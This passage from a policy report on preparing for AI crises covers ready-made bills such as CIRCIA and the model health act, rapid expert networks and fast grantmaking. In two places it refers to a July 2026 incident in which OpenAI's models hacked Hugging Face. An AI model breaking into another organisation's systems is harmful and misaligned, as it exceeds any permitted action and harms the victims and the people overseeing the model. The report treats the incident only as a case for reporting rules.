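Even then, Congress took 15 months to pass the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It did so in March 2022, after a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial Pipeline and Russia had invaded Ukraine. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) connects the law to all three events. Congress evidently needed repeated shocks to act, even with a finished draft.

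CIRCIA kept the draft's 72-hour deadline but starts it later, when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred rather than when it first becomes aware that one is possible. Congress added a 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments and some means of enforcement, which the draft lacked. It also kept the draft's largest gap, leaving CISA to define which companies and incidents the law covers.

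CISA has still not finished its incident-reporting rule. The agency proposed it in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the rule was still pending there on 10 November, and until it takes effect only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Nearly six years after SolarWinds, a company in FireEye's position would still not have to report to the agency.

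A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security caused part of the delay, but much of the dispute is about what the law left open. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 post by the law firm Wiley, lists the issues that companies can still raise with the White House, including who must report, what triggers a report, and how the rule fits with other reporting laws. The Solarium draft had addressed the last issue directly, since a report to any other agency would not have counted. A group that wants an AI reporting law should expect and budget for the same fight, whether it hopes to widen or narrow the rule.

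The commission's own scorecard counts CIRCIA as fully implemented, because it treats a recommendation as implemented once Congress has passed a law, the president has signed an order or someone has taken other definitive action. This definition affects the widely repeated figure that about 80% of the recommendations have been adopted or implemented, which appears in Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* (2025) and in gabsherm's post on preparing for AI crises. The figure matches the sum of the 2024 scores for "implemented" (48%) and "nearing implementation" (32%).

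The latest scores, from October 2025, are lower. Ma and Montgomery rated 35% of the original 82 recommendations as implemented, 34% as nearing implementation and 17% as on track. Nearly a quarter of those once rated as fully implemented had lost that status, the first large reversal in five years of scoring. The report attributes the reversal to budget and staff cuts, closed programmes and empty leadership posts. Its lowest rating is for ideas that have stalled for now but are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action".

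### A model health law drafted in weeks

Unlike the Solarium staff, who wrote their bills before the crisis, the lawyers behind the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act wrote theirs during one. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked a law centre run jointly by Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities to draft a law that any state could adopt. A team led by the health lawyer Lawrence Gostin released a first draft on 23 October and a revised one on 21 December.

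Under the model act, a governor could declare a public health emergency. Officials could then order people into isolation or quarantine, require medical examinations, and take control of hospitals and drug supplies. The team could work this fast because Gostin had spent years arguing that state public health laws were out of date, and a separate project to write a model public health law was under way before the attacks.

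The act spread quickly. By July 2006, the law centre had counted bills or resolutions based on it in 44 states, and 38 states and Washington, DC, had passed at least one. This count is generous because it includes any state that enacted part of the act or something closely related, and few states adopted the whole text.

Civil-liberties groups objected at once. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the act defined an emergency too loosely, gave governors too much unchecked power, and did too little to protect medical privacy. George Annas, a professor of health law, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002 that coercion was the wrong approach, because people who feared they had been exposed to anthrax had sought treatment on their own, and threatening them with quarantine might lead them to avoid doctors.

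Gostin replied that states already had powers of compulsion, often under statutes many decades old that gave patients less protection. The model act confined the strongest powers to a declared emergency, which would lapse after 30 days unless the governor renewed it. The legislature could end the emergency by majority vote, and people in quarantine could go to court with a lawyer. Annas was comparing the act with voluntary cooperation, while Gostin was comparing it with the laws in force. Both comparisons are fair, and a group writing an emergency AI law should be ready to make both. In response to the criticism, the December version loosened some of the most criticized provisions, and the drafters presented it as a basis for discussion.

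### Whether circulation matters more than the draft

If gabsherm is right that AI safety advocates lack relationships more than they lack drafts, they should concentrate on showing existing proposals to legislative staff, so that the staff remember one when the problem becomes urgent.

The Solarium case only partly supports this. The commission gave all its bills to the staff of the relevant committees, and about half of its legislative recommendations made it into the defence bill. The content of the proposals helps explain which ones succeeded, but circulation can't, because staff received all of them. The failures included a national privacy law, legal liability for companies that sell insecure products, and new cybersecurity committees that would have taken power from existing ones. Each of these threatened somebody powerful or fell under a committee that had no part in writing the defence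 bill.

The US Treasury's plan for rescuing banks is a counterexample, because hardly anyone in Congress had seen it. In April 2008, two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo of about ten pages called "Break the Glass" on how the government might spend $500 billion buying troubled mortgage assets from banks. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, the Treasury drew on these ideas and sent Congress a three-page bill asking for $700 billion. (gabsherm's account treats the two documents as one.) The Treasury didn't need to circulate its plan beforehand, since it was the institution everyone else turned to. But the surprise hurt the bill. The House voted the rescue down on 29 September, and the version that passed four days later was far longer, with added oversight and limits on executive pay.

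An insider can do without circulating a draft, though this has drawbacks, and an outsider probably can't. Nobody has tested this properly. Researchers can't count the drafts that sat unread in a think tank's files, so the known cases are nearly all successes. Still, the deciding factor in both of these cases seems to have been a person with influence over a bill that was already moving. A group with 100 hours left would probably do better to look for such a person than to email the draft to another 200 offices.

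### What research on model bills shows

State legislatures often copy bills. In 2019, a joint investigation by *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model texts written by interest groups. It found more than 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely over eight years, and more than 2,100 of them had become law. That is about one in five, compared with roughly one in six of the gun bills that Luca and colleagues counted. The comparison is loose, and it doesn't show that copying helps a bill pass, because interest groups push hardest in states where they expect to win.

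In a 2014 article, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators relied more on model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group with corporate members, when they had little staff, time or experience. Part-time legislators who share one aide need text, and they will take it from whoever offers it. By the same logic, an AI governance group or its opponents may get more use out of a finished bill in a small state's legislature than in Congress, where committees have their own lawyers.

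Copying also spreads mistakes. In 2011, a Florida legislator introduced a resolution on corporate taxes that still contained ALEC's mission statement. That mistake was only embarrassing, but a bad definition of "AI model" could end up in ten states before anyone noticed.

### Treaties kept in reserve

Chatham House proposes the same approach internationally, with "off-the-shelf" treaties that governments negotiate or draft in calm periods and adopt when a crisis makes them possible. Its precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of powerful greenhouse gases to the treaty protecting the ozone layer. A US-led draft had been ready for years before governments agreed, though the United States, Canada and Mexico had repeatedly proposed versions of it in open negotiations rather than holding it in reserve. Countries still had to ratify the amendment after adopting it, and the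 United States did so only in 2022.

The paper sets three conditions for such a draft. Governments must settle its core in advance, including the main obligations, the technical and political wording and, in general terms, how to manage compliance. The rest should consist of modules that they can choose to suit the crisis, with a way to amend the text later. The draft should also rely on existing enforcement bodies.

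The first condition is the hardest to meet. If Washington and Beijing could agree on the main obligations of an AI treaty now, there would be much less deadlock to break. Chatham House proposes separating drafting from commitment. Diplomats could settle the wording and leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty for a later stage of approval. That makes it easier to take part, but it leaves the most divisive questions for the middle of a crisis, when, according to the paper, governments should not be starting from scratch.

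At least one full draft already exists. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, published an international agreement drafted article by article. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, well below what today's leading models need, and would track AI chips to verify compliance. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. In terms of the six stages, they have bill text and an explanation but no sponsor. Publishing the draft is still useful because critics can now criticise the verification scheme clause by clause. Groups that oppose such limits could prepare in the same way, for example by drafting an agreement under which countries share incident reports in return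 for access to AI chips.

Chatham House also makes the more modest proposal of preparing institutions instead of treaties. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to cover a market shock caused by AI. An organisation can adopt such a protocol within its current mandate, without a new treaty.

### China's standing emergency framework

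China has taken this institutional route at home, running a single national system for emergencies of every kind since the early 2000s. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, watching for early signs, rescue, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new national plan added AI security incidents to a list of dangers to monitor and prevent, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

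In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and steps for each of the four phases. Zhang and colleagues describe them as China's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for this technology.

With an existing system, officials know who is in charge before anything happens, but they tend to treat a new danger like the old ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and its preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. The researchers want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

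Other countries also have emergency laws, and groups there could draft amendments that add AI incidents to them. Such an amendment may be two pages long instead of fifty, and a legislature can pass it without creating a new agency. It is worth drafting alongside any larger bill, though the group should first check which powers the existing law would make available in an AI incident.

### When the text was written for something else

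The main danger of a ready-made draft is that people will use it whether or not it fits the incident. A group that has spent hundreds of hours on a bill will be tempted to see every incident as a reason to pass it. Critics made a similar complaint about the USA PATRIOT Act, which drew on surveillance proposals that officials had favored before the September 11 attacks.

A law can also be used for something other than its original purpose. Congress approved the 2008 bank rescue as a plan to buy troubled mortgage assets. Within two weeks, the Treasury had decided to buy bank shares instead, and by the end of the year it was lending some of the money to carmakers. Similarly, New Jersey passed a version of the model health act in 2005, when terrorism was still fresh in people's minds, and Governor Phil Murphy used it in March 2020 to declare an emergency over COVID-19. The declaration expired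 every 30 days unless he renewed it, as Gostin's team had intended, and he kept renewing it for more than a year.

Neither case is simply a failure. Many economists thought buying shares was the better plan, and it was possible only because Congress had worded the law broadly. New Jersey needed some legal basis for responding to a pandemic. Broad wording lets a law cover events nobody foresaw, but it also gives officials powers that legislators never debated. Drafters have to choose between these risks clause by clause, and might reasonably use broad wording for a duty to report and narrow wording for a power to shut systems down.

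Before sending out an old draft, a group can check it against the facts of the new event. Suppose it had written an AI bill modelled on CIRCIA and released it in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. CIRCIA requires the organisation that suffers an attack to report it, so the bill would have required a report from Hugging Face, which had disclosed the break-in anyway, and nothing from OpenAI, whose models carried it out. The bill would also have needed to require a report from the developer, with a deadline counted from when the developer has reason to believe its model was responsible. Someone who knows the draft well and notices the gap could write that clause in an afternoon.

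## Building an expert network that can answer within hours

An expert who can fix a bill in an afternoon is little help if the legislator's office has never heard of them. The best evidence on whether expert networks change what officials do comes from *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021), a randomised trial in the US Congress.

### The Research-to-Policy Collaboration trial

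The trial tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that ran during the 116th Congress in 2019 and 2020. The researchers randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to either the programme or a control group that received publicly available research materials. They also randomly assigned 226 academics to either the programme or a standard set of training materials.

For each legislative office in the programme, a trained go-between first asked an aide what the office was working on and what evidence it lacked. The programme then put academics with matching expertise into a rapid-response team, trained them, and brought them to meet the aide. Afterwards the office could ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness for a hearing or comments on the wording of a bill.

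About six months later, programme offices valued research as a way of understanding issues 7% more than control offices did. They did not value it more for shaping a policy directly (instrumental use) or for defending or attacking an existing proposal (tactical use). The programme also seems to have changed what offices wrote. About 23% more programme offices than control offices introduced a child-and-family bill containing research language, although the two groups were equally likely to introduce child-and-family bills in general. It is unclear from the paper whether 23% means percentage points. If it does, and the groups were the same size, the gap is about eleven offices.

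For AI policy, these results are encouraging but limited. The trial covered child and family policy, where academics have decades of studies to draw on, while an AI specialist may have to interpret an incident from that morning. The follow-up was short. The researchers counted bills that offices introduced, not laws that Congress passed, and a bill could qualify merely by calling for more research. Nor did they measure whether a fast answer was worth more than a slow one. (Trials of crisis messages to legislators come closer to that question, but they test emails, not relationships.)

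*Evidence use in child welfare policy tied to legislative success across states* (Buttikofer, 2026) describes an analysis of 27,703 state bills on child abuse and neglect, in which the bills that became law were 25 to 27% more likely to contain research language. But bills with sponsors from both parties also cited research more often, and such bills probably pass more easily anyway. The study comes from the same Penn State centre as the trial.

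*Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation* gives a less favourable account of the programme. Guillot-Wright and Oliver sat in on 24 of the meetings and interviewed aides, academics and programme staff. They concluded that aides' attitudes to evidence had not changed, which conflicts with the 7% change found in the trial. Both findings could be right, because 7% is only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which an interviewer could easily miss.

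They also found that the meetings rarely led to lasting ties between aides and academics. One academic wondered whether the work just "disappears into the ether of the Hill". Aides instead got to know the programme's staff and went back to them with questions. The programme didn't intend this, but it may suit an emergency. An aide with only an hour would rather call one familiar coordinator than choose among forty professors. An organisation copying the model should therefore treat the coordinator as the most important hire, and have a deputy whom the offices also know.

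### How to build a network

The first job is to find out what officials need. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence in an early pilot of the programme. An AI group could ask each aide which bills the office expects to work on and which question nobody could answer after the last incident. It should also ask how the office wants to be helped. Some aides in the trial found a room full of academics "overwhelming" and wanted to know the topics beforehand so that the right colleague could attend.

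Marketing does not seem to help recruit experts. Scott and colleagues ran 23 quick experiments on how to enlist academics and keep them involved. Messages about the benefits of taking part did no better than plain ones, and sometimes did worse. Invitations from a colleague in the same field worked better than invitations from programme staff. Academics ignored or disliked digital badges, but they welcomed an award with a letter of recognition that they could show their university.

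Vetting should cover more than a candidate's publication record. A sensible test is to give each candidate a realistic question and ninety minutes, then see whether a non-specialist can follow the answer and whether the candidate admits what they don't know. The network also needs people who disagree with one another about AI risk, or offices on one side of the argument will soon stop calling.

Conflicts of interest are harder to handle in AI than in child welfare. Since AI companies hold most of the relevant information, the people best able to explain an incident may work for the company that caused it, or hold its shares. Excluding them all would deprive the network of knowledge it needs, so a better rule is for every member to declare employers, shareholdings, grants and paid advice, and update the list yearly. The coordinator passes the relevant entries to the office along with each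 answer. Nobody answers a question alone if it concerns their own employer or funder.

Training should be short and take place shortly before the event. The congressional programme began with six sessions and later replaced the live lectures with recorded videos, which most academics never watched. According to Guillot-Wright and Oliver, participants got the most from an in-person preparation session just before the meetings. Members also need to learn to explain the evidence without lobbying. Some universities have stricter rules on lobbying than the law does, so members should get their employer's permission before an emergency.

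The programme sends each request to between 10 and 50 academics and uses whatever comes back. That works for a fact sheet due next week, but somebody has to be on call to give an answer within hours. Suppose each specialist on the rota has a 50% chance of being free in any two-hour period. With four on call, the chance that at least one is free is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. After a major incident, employers and journalists will want the same people, and each person's chance of being free might fall to 20%. The chance that at least one of the four is free then drops to 59%, and the network needs eleven people to get above 90%. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each member's availability is independent of the others'. It helps to include some people with no emergency duties, such as retired officials and academic lawyers.

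Response times should depend on the question. The times below are suggestions that nobody has tested.

| Request | Reply within | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is this news report technically plausible? | 2 hours | One specialist on call, by phone |
| What would this clause do in practice? | 1 day | A lawyer and a technical specialist, in writing |
| Can you brief the committee's staff? | 2 days | Two specialists who disagree, with the coordinator |
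| Can you provide a witness for a hearing? | 1 week | A member with hearing practice and a full declaration of interests |

Answering ordinary questions keeps the network active between crises. This takes less time than many academics fear. In the pilot, around 30 academics spent a total of about 288 hours responding to requests, though those who also met aides in person spent more time. Scott and colleagues put the cost at about $1,600 per congressional office and $444 per request. Serving 40 offices at that rate would cost $64,000, but the pilot's experts were volunteers and were not paid to be on call overnight. The coordinator should also call the people on the rota every few months without warning, since experts change jobs and aides change offices.

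### What medical researchers had ready before COVID-19

Medical researchers have gone further than most in preparing work that can start on command. After the 2009 flu pandemic and the appearance of MERS in 2012, Britain kept a "sleeping" set of protocols and agreements for studying the next outbreak. Its core came from the International Severe Acute Respiratory and emerging Infections Consortium (ISARIC), a network of clinical researchers. The World Health Organization's ethics committee approved the network's protocol in April 2013, according to *Liver injury in hospitalized patients with COVID-19*.

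The British team activated its study on 17 January 2020, two weeks before the country reported its first confirmed case. By 19 April, 2,468 nurses, administrators and medical students had enrolled 20,133 patients, about a third of all COVID-19 admissions in England, Scotland and Wales, at 208 hospitals (Docherty, Harrison and colleagues, 2020, *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19*).

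Two features of the protocol would be worth copying. It let hospitals enrol patients with a "high likelihood" of infection, because a new disease might have no diagnostic test. Similarly, a template for briefing officials on an AI incident should still work when nobody knows which model was involved. The protocol also had tiers, so a busy hospital could copy details from routine records, while one with more staff could also collect blood samples. An expert network could offer a ten-minute phone call as its lowest tier.

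The investigators of RECOVERY, the British trial of COVID-19 treatments, began drafting its protocol on 9 March 2020, sought approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, according to Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022) in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. By 8 June the trial had 11,303 patients, and eight days later the investigators announced that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. The announcement came 99 days after drafting began.

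What the investigators did have was a proven method. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the design to a heart-attack trial of the 1980s, which succeeded partly because it asked so little of busy hospital staff. RECOVERY also drew on people who had run large trials before. An AI group with experienced staff may therefore be able to write a good proposal in ten days, whereas a group of newcomers might need the text ready in advance. RECOVERY had the National Health Service behind it as well, with hospitals across the country and shared patient records, and no AI network has anything similar. (Money is a separate bottleneck, which Fast Grants tried to remove for COVID-19 scientists.)

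The independent committee that monitored the trial's safety is a useful model for an expert panel. The investigators made it larger than usual in case members fell ill, and appointed two statisticians who checked each other's work. Members declared their conflicts of interest, and the University of Oxford insured them against legal action. The UK medicines regulator asked them several times to suspend recruitment or hand over interim safety data, including deaths. The committee released some other safety figures but kept the interim death rates secret, because a leak could have stopped the trial before it had a reliable answer. Officials will also press AI experts for early conclusions, so a network should decide beforehand what it will decline to say.

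### What the inquiry criticised about SAGE

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is closer to what an AI group might want, because its job is to advise ministers. It has no permanent members. According to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), it exists only when the government's emergency committee, COBR, activates it, and the Government Office for Science then brings in experts to suit the emergency. This avoids paying for a standing panel with the wrong skills, but officials must know whom to call, and they may just call people they already know.

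The Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2024) told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the SAGE model was sound, and that SAGE had produced advice quickly and could bring in whatever expertise it needed. The inquiry's main criticisms, in July 2024 and November 2025, were mostly not about speed. Its first report found that groupthink often undermined the advice. According to Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, the later report found that containment had failed by 12 March 2020, but that the scientists did not recommend a change because they didn't know how far the virus had spread. Experts who are available within an hour can still give bad advice without current data. For AI incidents, the data may be in a company's logs, so a network needs contacts who can get information out of the company as well as people who can interpret it.

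The advice was also too narrow. The inquiry found little evidence that decision-makers in any of the four UK nations received substantive economic modelling, according to a passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Ministers kept saying they were "following the science", which suggested that SAGE alone was behind their decisions. The inquiry thought this might have contributed to the threats and abuse some experts suffered. It didn't help that the government kept the names of SAGE's participants secret until May 2020.

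The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance Wales Module 2B* recommended that GO-Science keep a register of willing experts from all four nations, covering many kinds of emergency, and that governments routinely publish technical advice and expert groups' minutes. The inquiry also wanted SAGE to recruit experts openly, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). The UK government has broadly agreed. An AI network can adopt most of this at little cost. It can advertise for members, include economists, publish its written answers once the urgent phase is over, and tell officials in advance that they may not present a political choice as the experts' decision.

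### From the Morris worm to WannaCry

Cybersecurity has had standing expert networks longer than any comparable field, and it got them after a crisis. On 2 November 1988, a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began copying itself across the early internet and overloaded several thousand computers. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day. Many of them already knew one another, but they depended on the network under attack, so sites that disconnected to protect themselves stopped receiving email about the fixes. Within hours, a friend of Morris's posted instructions for stopping the worm, but the message took more than a day to get through.

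That December, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now known as CERT/CC. Its founders reasoned that no single organisation could employ enough specialists for every type of computer, so the centre would keep a small staff and a list of outside experts to call in as needed. Other organisations set up their own teams, which had trouble coordinating when another worm spread in 1989. The following year they formed an association, FIRST, that still connects such teams worldwide. One lesson from 1988 is that any AI network should keep its members' phone numbers on paper.

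The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 tested a more mature version of these arrangements. Companies and government shared much of the information through informal contacts, which Wilkinson and colleagues think may have sped up the response. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was only months old, but others accepted its lead because of its technical reputation.

Hospitals had a worse experience. Some shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. The National Audit Office later found that the health service had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack, and that it was unclear at first who was in charge. Informal networks work well for people who are already in them. After an AI incident, a Senate committee chair who knows researchers at a frontier lab will get a call back, while a state legislator in Nebraska may not. To serve both,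 a network has to publish a phone number that people outside it can call.

Wilkinson and colleagues also see a limit to what experts can settle among themselves. In their view, informal coordination was enough for WannaCry because the crisis was narrow and technical, with a fairly simple fix. If an AI incident set the United States against China, specialists could still establish what had happened, but political leaders would have to negotiate the response.

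### Fellowships and the argument over who pays

A funder can place a specialist inside an office rather than wait for the office to call. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has done the same with technologists since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, places specialists in AI and other emerging technologies in government and think tanks.

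A fellow can answer a question in minutes, knows what the legislator cares about, and can tell which outside expert to believe. But fellowships reach few offices. In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023), Crowley and Scott note that such programmes require full-time placements and take only a handful of scientists a year. Fellows also leave, often after a year, and take their contacts with them. Fellowships and on-call networks probably work best together, since a fellow knows when to ring an expert and what to ask.

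The fellows' funding has become controversial. In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon was placing AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Critics said a wealthy funder was buying influence and drawing Congress's attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and towards speculative catastrophes. They also thought the licensing rules that some of its grantees favoured would help leading AI companies shut out competitors. The foundation's main donor had invested in one of those companies, Anthropic. Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their views on AI risk, that the host offices chose them and directed their work, and that the foundation had no say in placements.

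Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through AAAS. The problem is therefore not limited to people who worry about catastrophe.

Horizon's reply is a good answer to the charge that funders give fellows instructions, but it is less convincing on selection. A funder that pays for AI specialists but not for other experts, such as labour economists, affects which problems an office has the staff to notice, even if nobody gives a fellow orders. Still, offices that turned down such help would rely more on the lobbyists who call every day, so refusing it would not make them neutral.

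Research on Congress gives some reason to think that both the hopes and the fears are exaggerated. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) studied science and engineering fellows and the staff they work with, and found that offices most often use scientific information to support positions they already hold. A fellow is therefore more likely to improve a senator's arguments than to change the senator's mind. AI may be an exception for a while, because many legislators have not yet taken a position on it. Nobody has measured whether offices with AI fellows sponsor different bills from similar offices without them. A fellowship with more willing offices than fellows could test this by assigning fellows by lottery, much as the congressional trial assigned its programme.

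Until then, disclosure is the obvious precaution. A fellowship can name its funders and their AI investments, cap the share of money from any single source, and show offices a fellow's declaration of interests before they accept the fellow. The same rules suit an on-call network, which has the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Standing networks in 2026

In cybersecurity, an official can call on CERT/CC, FIRST's member teams, and national bodies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In health, ISARIC is still operating. COBR can activate SAGE for any emergency that needs scientific advice, including one involving AI.

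Most of the standing expertise on AI is in government institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An international network has linked several of these institutes since 2024. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues were still urging governments to give the institutes formal powers to respond to crises, on top of advising and monitoring risks. The United Nations also has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but its main product is an annual report, which is of little use to lawmakers who need an answer within hours.

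Legislatures are less well served because the US centre belongs to the executive branch. A congressional aide or state legislator can't count on it for an overnight answer, especially when asking whether the executive branch has made a mistake. Civil society groups could fill that gap, and it may be best to start with the states, where legislators have fewer staff.

The congressional model is already spreading in other fields. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* describes a Texas version that recruits public health researchers and adapts the work to the state's legislative timetable. A larger trial on drug and alcohol policy, registered as Penn State's *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use*, covers 30 states. Despite the different subject, its results should help an AI group decide whether to pay for a network in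 a state capital or spend the money in Washington.

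## Getting money out in days

Volunteers can answer an aide's question for free, but a group needs money to hire a lawyer for two weeks, run a poll or put a second person in Washington. It needs that money while the policy window is open, and most grants arrive after the window closes.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, much of it to AI safety work. Applications for its main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and the fund planned to announce its choices in September and pay by the end of the year. A group that saw an opportunity in the July hack of Hugging Face had missed the deadline by three months and would have had to wait for the following round. By mid-September, the window before the midterm elections had practically shut.

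Funders have reasons for slow grant cycles. A deadline lets them compare applications side by side, and outside reviewers catch weak ones. Public funders also spend taxpayers' money and have less tolerance for failure, as the economist Donna Ginther told *Nature* in *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on a grant application, according to a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*. But established funders can move quickly when they choose to. *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research* describes how Canada's health research agency, during the SARS outbreak, received 18 applications within two weeks and approved four within ten days of submission.

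The best-known example of fast grantmaking comes from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Fast Grants in April 2020

When the first US lockdowns began in March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, found that leading virologists were waiting for permission to spend their existing grants on the new virus. With the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, they set up Fast Grants, which opened about ten days after they had the idea. Scientists could apply in under 30 minutes for between $10,000 and $500,000, and the founders promised a decision within 48 hours.

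The organisers expected a few hundred applications and got 4,000 in the first week. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, sorted through them. At least three reviewers read every application that won money, but support from one or two enthusiasts was enough. Within days, the programme had committed about $21 million to 127 projects and stopped taking applications until it could raise more money, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. It eventually gave out more than $50 million to over 260 projects.

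The founders estimate that each reviewer worked 20 to 40 hours over the life of the programme, which received more than 6,000 applications. That works out at four to eight minutes of reviewers' time per application. The founders say they were trying to spot promising projects quickly and were not aiming for perfection or fairness.

They also say that the first grants went out within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) reports that a Toronto paediatrician applied on 6 April, got approval on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. The decision took ten days instead of the promised two, which suggests that the promise was hard to keep for everybody, but this was still far quicker than the NIH.

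An AI funder would need a head start like the one the founders had. Cowen chaired the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University that already ran a quick grants programme called Emergent Ventures, so the legal structure and payment system were in place and one person could approve grants. The founders also accepted only scientists who ran their own labs and were already working on COVID-19, so the money expanded existing work. The equivalent in AI policy would be to fund groups that already have a draft and know the committee staff, and to wait for a calmer period to fund new organisations.

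Individual donors were quicker than institutions. Several people gave seven-figure sums without speaking to the founders, while relatively few organisations contributed. Anyone planning to raise money from foundations after an AI incident should probably get the foundations' commitments beforehand.

Fast funding did not shorten the other delays. Fast Grants paid for a number of US drug trials, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards were slow to approve them. The programme could also pay only as quickly as a university could receive the money, according to its website, Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*. An advocacy group can face similar delays. If its board must approve any new contract and next meets in five weeks, a grant that arrives this week can't pay for a new contract until then.

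### Whether the grants made a difference

The founders later surveyed their recipients. Sixty-four per cent replied that the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% that the grant had sped it up by a few months. (*Nature* gives the first figure as 67%, from 80 respondents.)

These answers are weak evidence. The respondents had received money and might want more, and the 80 who answered were less than a third of the recipients. Scientists also can't easily know what would have happened without the grant. Many applicants told Cowen in spring 2020 that they expected other money in four to six months if they were lucky, and the founders concede that most recipients might have found funding eventually. A project that went ahead only because of the grant could still be a bad project, or one that another lab would have done instead.

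Comparing grantees with applicants who narrowly missed out would be much more informative. Somebody with the thousands of rejected applications and the reviewers' scores could check whether those applicants found money elsewhere, how long it took, and what they published. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023), Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, complained that attempts to improve science funding usually come with good intentions but no good evidence of whether they worked.

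Some projects clearly produced useful results. A Yale team, which had been unable to get timely money from its own school of public health, showed that saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs. The founders think the programme made some quite important work happen perhaps six months sooner, but made no difference to when vaccines arrived.

Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, accept that fast funding succeeded in the pandemic but argue that adopting it widely would reduce transparency and equity, and that the promised gains in creativity and efficiency probably wouldn't appear. The founders' account partly supports the equity objection. They had expected to find overlooked researchers outside the famous universities, yet a large share of the grants went to people at top-twenty institutions. Speed also favours some applicants. When the Dutch research council opened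 a first-come, first-served call one Friday, it had enough applications by the following Tuesday to use up the budget, and researchers with caring responsibilities could not respond as quickly as others.

Rapid grantmaking was also older than the publicity suggested. According to the Chronicle, the US National Science Foundation has made rapid grants since 1990 by skipping outside review, and it now caps them at $200,000 each.

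The useful distinction for AI policy is Holmes and Rubin's, between emergencies and ordinary times. A funder can keep its normal process for most of its money and use a quick one only when waiting would make the grant worthless. Afterwards it can publish who got what and why, which would answer part of the complaint about transparency without delaying the grants.

### What companies funded after Heartbleed

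In cybersecurity, companies rather than philanthropists supplied the emergency money. On 7 April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted connections for much of the web. Attackers could use the flaw to steal passwords and encryption keys. At the time, OpenSSL had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

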